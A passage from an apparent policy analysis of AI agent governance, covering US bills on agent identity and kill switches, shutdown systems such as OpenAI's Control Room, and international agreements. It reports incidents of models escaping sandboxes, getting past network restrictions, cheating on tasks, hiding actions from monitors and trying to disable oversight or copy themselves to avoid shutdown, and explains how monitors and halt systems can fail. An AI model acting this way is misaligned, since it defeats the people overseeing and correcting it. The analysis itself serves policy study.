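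The bill would have NIST write standards for finding and controlling such agents. Under these standards, an organisation would keep a continuously updated inventory of all its agents and verify who built and who operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word. It would also monitor agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and actions beyond their limits, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any moment. The standards would also cover logs, which Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* calls "tamper-proof", though a chain of check values can only reveal tampering.

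NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents, but the standards would be voluntary for most other organisations. The bill could still affect a large developer that wants government contracts.

The bill's main strength is that it starts with a problem organisations can solve themselves. A hospital can't limit an agent if it doesn't know that a member of staff has installed it. But an inventory of the hospital's own agents doesn't identify agents that visit from outside, which was the Japanese company's problem. That company would benefit only if the identity standards later spread to public websites.

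Several of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest in it. Infoblox, which sells tools for managing the domain name system (the internet's address book), praised the bill for using that system to find agents. Another supporter, GoDaddy, sells domain names. Their interest doesn't make the approach wrong, and using an existing open system could keep a single AI company from controlling agent identities.

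### What the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would forbid

A different House bill, H.R. 9915, applies to software visiting other people's websites. Reps. Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lee argues that many companies can't tell who is visiting their sites or whether bots are taking their content by deception. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, says its members are "drowning in bot traffic".

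The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a bot broadly enough to include AI agents. A bot is a "stealth bot" if it requests access without disclosing its identity and purpose, including how it will use the page's content. The bill would prohibit using a stealth bot in a way reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a website's technical or commercial operation. It would also prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as a human in connection with a generative AI model or service. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents.

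Lee's office describes the bill as requiring crawlers to identify themselves. But as Brown (2026) points out in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, the rule on stealth bots covers an unidentified bot only if its access is also likely to cause harm.

The agent that overloaded the Japanese site would be a clear example of a stealth bot if it hid what it was and the law applied to the case. An agent that sent the same thousands of requests but identified itself truthfully would not be one. The bill would help the company find out whom to complain to, but it would not limit traffic.

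The ban on posing as a human could affect many more agents, because it applies even when no harm occurs and consumer agents generally run on generative models. It could become difficult to decide whether a provider has intentionally disguised an agent that works in an ordinary browser, and the bill would not let the Commission issue regulations to settle this. Like Warner's bills, this one and the Stop Rogue AI Act will lapse unless the current Congress passes them.

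### The cost to anonymity

Some people have good reasons to hide that they are using automated tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of The Markup, a nonprofit news site that investigated Amazon's search results. The reporters made their software look like an ordinary Firefox browser so that they could see what customers saw. They found that Amazon tended to place its own brands and exclusive products above competitors with higher ratings. ProPublica, another nonprofit newsroom, used a simulated customer to show that Amazon steered shoppers towards more expensive products.

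If these tools had announced themselves, Amazon could have blocked them or shown them different results. EFF notes that Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers using automated tools to study misinformation on its platform. Security researchers also need to see what a suspicious site shows to ordinary visitors. The Internet Archive (2026) points out that libraries use crawlers to preserve pages before they disappear.

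H.R. 9915 would not necessarily outlaw The Markup's method, because a small number of requests is unlikely to strain Amazon's computers. A company might still argue that damaging findings burden its "commercial operation". If a newsroom repeated the investigation with an AI agent posing as a customer, it could break the ban on disguised bots even if it put no burden on the site. An exception for journalism and research would reduce this risk, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

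New York's legislature has passed a stricter bill for news websites, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act. EFF says it would require anyone crawling such a site to reveal who they are and all possible future uses of the data. Publishers could also get court orders to identify an anonymous crawler's operator without evidence that the operator had broken the law. Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted in June that Governor Hochul would probably not act on the bill until after the November election.

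EFF also opposes a technical route to the same result. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, is developing a way for bots to sign their requests. EFF warns that websites could then admit only bots on an approved list and charge for a place on it, shutting out archivists, researchers and new companies. This could happen without a law, since each website decides which bots to admit. Cloudflare relays so much web traffic that a change in its default settings could affect millions of sites.

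Ordinary users could lose privacy too. If an agent showed the same identity everywhere, a pharmacy, a debt adviser and a political group could discover that they had the same visitor. People who don't use agents might have to prove that they are human. Lamo and Calo (2019) saw a related problem in laws that require bots to label themselves. Although the label names no one, authorities enforcing the law may have to find out who is behind an unlabelled account, which may belong to a person who wanted to speak anonymously.

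EFF argues that the real problem for websites is too many requests, and that they should limit traffic instead of unmasking visitors. This is partly right, because knowing an agent's name does not reduce the load from its requests. But to limit a visitor, a website has to recognise that visitor when it returns. Blocking one address at a time does little against the crawlers Brown describes, which use generic browser labels and home internet addresses to look like many different people.

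### Proving authority without a name

Websites may be able to recognise an agent without learning who owns it. Hadfield and colleagues describe a proposal from a workshop of 25 experts in August 2026, based on "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers". The person or company responsible for an agent registers with an independent registry and receives an identifier. A website can confirm that someone is responsible for the agent, but only the registry knows who. "Pairwise" normally means that each website gets a different identifier for the same agent, so a pharmacy and a debt adviser, for example, can't match their records.

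The registry could also hold a profile of each agent, with details such as its model and permissions. A website would request only the information it needs. A news site might require nothing, a shop might confirm that the identifier is valid, and a bank might require proof that the agent may transfer $10,000. If an agent caused harm, the victim could use a legal process to get the owner's name. The proposal needs no new law and could start with existing standards.

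In the pump seals case, if the identifier had been tied to the owner rather than to each agent, the Japanese company could have seen that dozens of accounts belonged to the same customer and enforced its limit of two without learning her name.

The registry would still hold everyone's name, so a theft of its data or an order from a hostile government could expose them all. A simple mistake at Moltbook exposed access tokens and affected more than a million agents. Splitting the data between two organisations would reduce the risk, but a court might order both to hand it over.

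Blind signatures, which David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, do not depend on trusting a registry. They let an issuer sign a token without seeing its serial number. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2024 Privacy Pass standard uses related techniques. A provider could give each customer 100 tokens a day, and a website could require one for every page. The website would know that each token was genuine, and the provider could not tell who had used it. This would limit traffic and protect readers' privacy, but nobody could trace the agent after a fraud. Tokens therefore suit reading public pages, while a traceable identifier makes more sense for opening accounts or moving money.

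Hadfield and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare agents with people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. A rule based on this distinction would not apply to most browsing, including about nine in ten of the requests in DataDome's sample of Muse traffic.

Neither method fully solves The Markup's problem, because a token or identifier meant for agents also reveals that the visitor is an agent. Reporters who need to see what a human customer sees would have to be allowed to visit public pages without either. They could do so if the law required a token or identifier only for accounts, payments and other consequential actions, though websites could still turn unidentified visitors away.

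Victims in other countries would also need a faster way to use the identifier than a lawsuit. The Japanese company's ordering system was down for six hours, but if the registry were in the United States, the company might wait months for a court to release the shop owner's name. The registry could forward an urgent complaint to the owner and her provider without telling the company who they are. The provider could then halt the run, and a court could decide later whether the company should learn her name.

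## The case for limits on agents and powers to shut them down

A provider can stop a running agent only if it has kept the technical means to do so, and US law doesn't yet require providers to keep them. Some lawmakers and AI safety groups want people to set advance limits on what an agent may access and do, and want someone to be able to stop it immediately. Their best-known proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Advance limits get less attention but could prevent more harm, because a shutdown begins only after someone has noticed a problem.

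Supporters also expect such controls to help business. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argues that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). He thinks customers will trust an agent with more important work if its developer can stop it.

### Limits on access, action, scale and the model

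A rule can restrict which systems and credentials an agent may use, which steps need a person's approval, or how many copies may run and for how long. It can also restrict the model itself. For the agent that ordered the pump seals, such limits might look like this:

| Limit on | Example | Who could enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent may visit only listed shops and use only the owner's credentials | Whoever runs the software that connects the agent to the internet | The agent finds another credential that works at a listed shop |
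| Action | The owner must approve each new account and each payment | The software that carries out the agent's requests, or the shop and the bank | The owner approves without reading |
| Scale | One copy may run for two hours and request 200 pages | The provider | The owner starts another run |
| The model | The model refuses to open false accounts, or the developer withholds it | The developer | A prompt injection gets around the refusal, or the owner picks another model |

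Limits on access work best when ordinary software outside the model enforces them. According to OpenAI, the agents that targeted real people in the British test had open internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. Clearer instructions might have helped, but a list of permitted addresses would also have restrained an agent that ignored its instructions.

OpenAI has since chosen the stricter method for its own training, cutting off internet access while it trains frontier models. Campbell (2026) reported the change in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It followed several months of tightening, which came at "great cost" and delayed the company's research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most consumer agents can't work this way because they need internet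 access for tasks such as placing orders.

The number of agents matters because an error that is trivial in one agent can be serious in thousands. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's safety measures, mentions a research project in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Running time matters too. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could upload its work to a public site, where earlier, less persistent models had given up. A 30-minute limit would have ended that attempt, but it would also end many useful tasks.

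The broadest limits apply to the model. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. Withholding a model also denies it to everyone who would use it well, including defenders, so it makes sense mainly where narrower limits can't contain the danger.

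An operator's limits protect against mistakes and hijackers, but an operator who wants to do harm can remove them. If the shop owner had told her agent to get around the purchase limit by any means, she probably would not have required it to ask her before opening accounts. Only the provider, the developer or the shop could have imposed a limit on her.

### Asking a person to approve

Human approval is the most familiar limit on agents' actions, but the time it takes adds up quickly. If an agent asks the shop owner for approval 12 times and she takes ten minutes to answer each request, her order takes two hours longer. If it asks while she is asleep, it waits until morning. Large groups of agents require even more review time. If 10,000 agents each made one request an hour and each request took 30 seconds to read, 84 people would have to read without a break.

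There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how often people approve agents' requests without reading them. The most relevant figures come from Anthropic, which wrote in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. In February it had reported that new users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently moved from checking every step to watching the whole run.

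A 93% approval rate could mean that people approve requests without reading them, or that they read every request and found most of them harmless. To find out which, researchers would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many people approve the harmful ones. Older research on browser warnings suggests that design affects how often people click through. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections, compared with 33% for Firefox users, although the two browsers also had different users and recorded repeat visits differently.

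One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to a sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent could do no serious harm inside it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI requires most employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to use Auto-Review, a feature that assesses potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. Auto-Review demands less of users' attention, but they see only the actions it flags as risky.

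OpenAI argues that checking individual actions is not enough when a model works for hours or weeks, because each step can look acceptable even when the run as a whole does not. The shop owner might reasonably approve one new account at a Japanese shop. She would notice the problem only if the request included the number of accounts the agent had already opened.

Human approval seems most useful for a few steps that are hard to reverse, such as paying a new supplier or deleting a mailbox. For the thousands of smaller steps, a fixed limit on access or scale takes less effort and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

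### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would apply to companies that run a powerful AI system and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

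CISA, the US cyber defence agency, would have 90 days after the bill became law to update these definitions, and would then revise them every year. The agency may need to close a gap in the revenue test. On a strict reading, a model released in March 2027 would not be covered until 2028, because it would have earned nothing in 2026.

A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop its system from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

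### What counts as loss of control

The government could use its emergency power only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. One type is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The other types, which require no minimum harm, are an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

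The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples are:

- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting
- changing its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

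These definitions sensibly let officials act before anyone dies, but they are very broad. A coding agent that quietly changed a security setting to finish its task might qualify even if nobody lost anything. But the agent that opened false accounts for pump seals may not count as a loss of control, because it was still pursuing its owner's goal.

### Orders, records and penalties

The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, would give the order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, warn affected users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical records.

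The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data recorded while the system ran). A shutdown under the bill would therefore stop the system from running but still let investigators study it. But the duty to preserve this material begins only with an order, and the bill doesn't say what a company must record before then.

The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own test. If the bill had been in force, the company could have waited until 4 August to report it, three weeks after the worst of the attack was over. A report that late could help prevent a repeat, but the government would need another source of information to stop an attack in progress.

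The maximum penalty for most violations is $2 million a day. It rises to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, such as ignoring a shutdown order. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* described the larger figure as a penalty per violation, which makes it sound much smaller than it is. A company that defied an order for ten days could owe up to $200 million.

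### The incidents the bill might miss

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a structured test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill's testing exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Even so, the bill covers a system only if the company offers it to others, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage.

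The office also cites the export controls on two Anthropic models in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the Commerce Department imposed them after hearing that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one model, Fable 5. A known weakness isn't a covered incident, because the emergency power applies only after something has happened. Congress could cover both cases by including internal tests that reach outside systems and allowing milder orders when there is strong evidence of imminent danger.

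In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a rival bill by Senator John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave control of the shutdown switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in September. Stan also reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order that month for the state to pursue a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and test it regularly.

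### What a shutdown can reach

An agent on a hosted model needs new output from that model for every decision. If the provider refuses its next request, the agent can't decide what to do next, even if the software around it is still running on the customer's computer. The provider can therefore stop any number of agents that depend on its service, though much of what they have already done will remain.

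| What the agent has set in motion | Does cutting off its model stop it? | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Its next decision | Yes | Nobody |
| An ordinary program it has started on another computer | No | Whoever controls that computer |
| A bank transfer it has sent | No | The banks, if the money is still there |
| A password or key it has stolen | No | The service that accepts it |
| A file it has published | No | Every site that holds a copy |
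| An agent it has started on another company's model | No | That company |

Leaked credentials can cause harm after an agent's run has ended. An internal OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Stopping the model would not have made the token secret again. OpenAI reports that, during the British test, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Only cancelling the token would have prevented its reuse.

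Trading firms faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. Switching it off did not reverse the trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. A limit on total orders would have stopped the program sooner, even if nobody understood the fault.

A provider may not control every machine that runs its model. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run in data centres around the world built to avoid any single point of failure. A shutdown order would have to reach every data centre running the model, and it would not affect copies of an open-weight model already downloaded.

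### How quickly one company can stop its agents

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for roughly two and a half hours until an employee shut it down, according to Stan. The company decided never to resume training that model. It halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers, 日本時事新聞 reports.

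In November OpenAI described a central halt system for its research. The company's *Control Room* says that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report, a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and sends the job's number to the halt system if it finds a serious problem. The next time that job asks for output, the servers that run the model check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to remove, arises because the servers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request afresh.

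Control Room works even if a researcher forgets to build a stop function into an experiment, because the servers make the check. It also covers every research job that uses a frontier model, so it is good evidence that a large developer can stop agents quickly across its own research machines. The 35-second figure doesn't apply to OpenAI's public services, which have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

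A hijacked agent that sends $290 every ten seconds could make three payments ($870) in 35 seconds and 900 payments ($261,000) in two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds start with the decision to stop. If the alert took 12 minutes to arrive, as it did in September, the agent could already have sent about $21,000.

Fast detection takes a lot of computing power. In August OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much as the monitored models used to produce their output. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have a way to stop their systems but would not require this monitoring. A company could therefore comply and still take days to notice that it had a reason to stop a system.

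### Misuse by a government

A power to shut down an AI service could become a way to punish its owner. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the government could use the bill "on a whim". But the bill would require officials to find that a covered incident had occurred, explain the order to Congress and defend it before a federal appeals court if the company sued.

Still, the safeguards are slow. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The bill sets no deadline for the court. All three officials involved in the order serve under the president, so the duty to consult offers little protection from a president who wants to hurt a particular company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its AI makes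 this a practical concern.

Supporters can answer that the government already has such power in a cruder form. The June export controls on foreign users led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone, because it could not check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls later that month. A specific law with reports and appeals would be better than improvising with export rules. But the bill doesn't prevent officials from using export controls again to avoid its conditions.

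Stock exchanges offer a better model for limiting discretion because they publish the triggers for a trading halt in advance. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index usually stops trading for 15 minutes. A shutdown law could set similarly concrete triggers and make each order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. Kennedy's approach would avoid government misuse more completely, but it would rely on companies to stop profitable systems themselves. OpenAI's staff let the July test continue after an alert, even though stopping it would have disrupted only an experiment.

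### Systems that depend on the model

A shutdown can also harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. Suppose a logistics company uses a hosted model to direct medicine deliveries to 200 hospitals, and another customer's agent on the same model attacks a bank. Shutting down the model would protect the bank but stop the deliveries. If the model's provider could identify the attacker's account, suspending it would protect the bank just as well without interrupting the deliveries.

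The bill encourages such narrow measures, and CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. However, the clause on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident. Congress could also require officials to weigh the damage a shutdown could cause.

Operators can reduce this damage by keeping a second model ready and practising the switch to it. They also need a safe way to stop an agent partway through a task. An agent that has taken a hospital's old booking system offline but has not yet started the new one may do more harm by stopping than by finishing. To stop safely, it would need to save its work and either restore the old system or hand the job to a person, which takes preparation and more than a few seconds.

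### The halt system as a target

A system that can stop every agent is valuable to an attacker. Criminals could threaten to use it unless a company paid, and a hostile state could disable an economy's AI services during a crisis. Agents may also try to disable the shutdown system. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that supports the bill, says that advanced models in controlled tests tried to switch off their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown.

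Designers have to choose what happens when the halt system fails. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, OpenAI's servers refuse all requests from the research jobs it covers, according to 凤凰网. An agent therefore can't escape by disabling Control Room, but an attacker who disables it can stop the company's research. That is reasonable for experiments, which can wait, but it would be dangerous for a model that directs medicine deliveries. It might be safer to let that model continue with reduced permissions while staff restore the controls.

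The bill doesn't give the government a switch of its own. The department would send an order and the company would carry it out, so a hacker who broke into the department's computers could not directly stop every covered model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes this reliance on profit-driven companies as a weakness. Relying on companies does slow the response, but it lets someone who knows the system question a forged or mistaken order before acting on it. Companies can add protection by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, while letting any member of the security team stop a single job.

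Other countries would have no say in these decisions, even though a shutdown in the United States could cut off their hospitals and companies. The bill also would not create a process for them to request one. If an American company's agents were disrupting a Japanese hospital, Japan's government could ask Washington for an order, but the secretary would have no duty to reply.

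## The case for international agreements on agents

An international agreement could create a duty to answer requests from abroad. Since 2025, scientists, company heads and UN officials have called for several kinds of agreement, ranging from a shared incident-reporting method to limits that bind every developer. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed in writing only to hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents.

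### The argument and its weak points

Supporters usually argue that agents act across borders, so the country with the weakest rules sets the level of safety for everyone. They also argue that no country or company will restrict itself unless its rivals do too. They conclude that states must agree on common limits.

Plenty of evidence shows that agents act across borders. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites a count of more than 135,000 publicly exposed copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, in 82 countries. Individuals and organisations run these agents independently, and the agents find one another through open registries, with no company coordinating them. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that the OpenAI agent that breached a government health site had accessed a database of health statistics, according to the Center on International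 Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Beijing Review, warns that agents cross borders instantly while each country's laws and emergency procedures for stopping them remain separate.

But crossing a border doesn't by itself create a need for international rules. An agent's developer, operator and the machine it runs on are each in some country, and that country can act against them. At Hugging Face, an American company's agents broke into another American company, so US rules could have covered both. The Australian case is better evidence of the need for international rules, because Australia can regulate what OpenAI sells there but has little say over how the company runs tests in the United States.

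A country with weak rules can undermine the rules of other countries, but only for some agents. Suppose nine countries make cloud companies check who their customers are and a tenth does not. A criminal can rent a machine in the tenth, run an open-weight model on it and attack the other nine. But the criminal can't get an unrestricted version of the best hosted models this way, because a few developers, mostly in the United States or China, control those models.

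Countries can also protect themselves without the consent of the country with the laxest rules. Many shipowners register their ships in countries with light rules. In 1982, European port authorities responded by agreeing to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports, and they can detain an unsafe ship wherever it is registered. Banks and shops could similarly turn away agents without a recognised identity. This would do little against an intruder who breaks in through a software flaw, so one country's lax rules matter most for deliberate attacks with open-weight models.

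The claim about rivals describes what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their agents or race ahead. Each outcome has a score, and higher is better.

| | B restrains its agents | B races ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains its agents | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races ahead | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

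Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI agents or race. If B restrains its agents, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraining its own. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining its agents. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they restrained their agents. An agreement can help by adding a penalty for racing.

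But the result depends on the scores. Suppose racing also lowers a country's score by 3 points because badly tested agents do most of their damage at home. Racing then brings 1 or −1, while restraint still brings 3 or 1, so both governments would hold back without an agreement. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this version fairly well, since it harmed an American company and set back OpenAI's own research.

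Yoshua Bengio also rejects the idea that companies are trapped in a race. In September he told the UN Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He said the companies could slow down if they chose to. OpenAI did halt its most advanced training that month without a treaty, but only for eleven days. The dilemma is more realistic for agents that a state builds to attack its rivals, because most of the damage would fall on someone else.

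Even if agents need international rules, states may not need a new agreement. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, already requires each member to have a contact point that can help foreign investigators at any hour. The United States, Japan and Brazil are members, but China and Russia are not. The treaty deals with crimes, and the pump seals case may not have involved one.

States can also sign an agreement and break it. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye reported fewer Chinese intrusions over the next year, but the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and China denied it. The agreement may have helped for a time, but it is weak evidence that rivals keep such promises.

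### What the calls ask for

The best-known appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It calls on governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Every provider of advanced AI would have to stay within the same thresholds, which would build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

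The call lets governments choose the red lines. Its organisers have suggested some, including a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. That would cover a government or company that deliberately released such an agent, but it is less clear whether it would cover OpenAI, whose agents escaped from a test. Negotiators would have to decide whether a red line forbids a developer's choice or an agent's behaviour. If it forbids the behaviour, a careful developer could break it by accident.

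*Cyberwar's New Frontier*, an April 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, proposes a narrower agreement in which the United States and China would ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

On 21 September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on agents and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports its findings on the Hugging Face incident. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel examined. Some hid their attempts to cheat, and some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group. The panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety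 instructions and conceal what they do.

The need for an international agreement depends partly on whether weak testing and monitoring or the training methods themselves are the bigger problem. Each country can act alone to require sealed test environments and proper monitoring. But if the training methods are at fault, every developer that uses them may produce similar agents, and one country's rules would not protect it from agents built elsewhere. The brief reviews practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reports and independent scrutiny. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that these may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

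The brief does not itself call for a treaty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explained in its preliminary report in July that its job is to inform policy without prescribing it. Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, went further when he addressed the Security Council two days after the brief appeared.

That session was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for international security. Four outside speakers made proposals, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

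- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licences for frontier developers.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also asked for fast, accurate incident reports and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new threats.
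- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess advanced models and verify one another's commitments, common tests, and a notification system for incidents that affect global security.
- Clement Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share their agents' full activity logs. He also wanted more use of open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries do not hold all the power.

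All four wanted incidents disclosed in some form, which makes this the proposal with the broadest support. It would require little change from OpenAI and Anthropic, since both had already published reports on their own incidents. Delangue's version would require more, and it needs a safeguard because a full log may contain stolen passwords or an unfixed flaw. A company would have to remove these or wait to publish until the victims had secured their systems.

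The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, made broader proposals to the Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and safeguards to match. He also asked states to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and accountability for companies. These are general aims with no stated deadline. His explicit request for a binding treaty concerned lethal autonomous weapons, not agents on the internet.

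### Where governments disagree

The US government supports talks but rejects international control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development or to constrain it with a new global structure (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). President Trump, who had spoken at the UN the day before, called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). The US held this position before the summer's incidents. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead.

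A defender of this position could argue that a global body would give power over American developers to governments that lose nothing from delays. Some of those governments might also use safety rules to justify censorship or surveillance. But the United States has itself agreed to a channel for AI incidents. For that channel to work well, the two sides must agree on what an incident is, and that definition would already be a small common rule.

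China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, its envoy Li Song said in April, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. At the Council, China's ambassador Fu Cong warned against forming technology cliques that make other countries take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He said countries should be free to choose their AI technology and urged them to promote open-source models.

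This position appeals to countries that have had little say over AI, and open models would reduce their dependence on foreign companies. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so promoting them makes some limits harder to enforce. Li's and Fu's reported statements also do not commit China to letting outsiders inspect its developers. The American and Chinese governments both have an interest in rules that fit their strengths. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, while China's approach relies on open ones.

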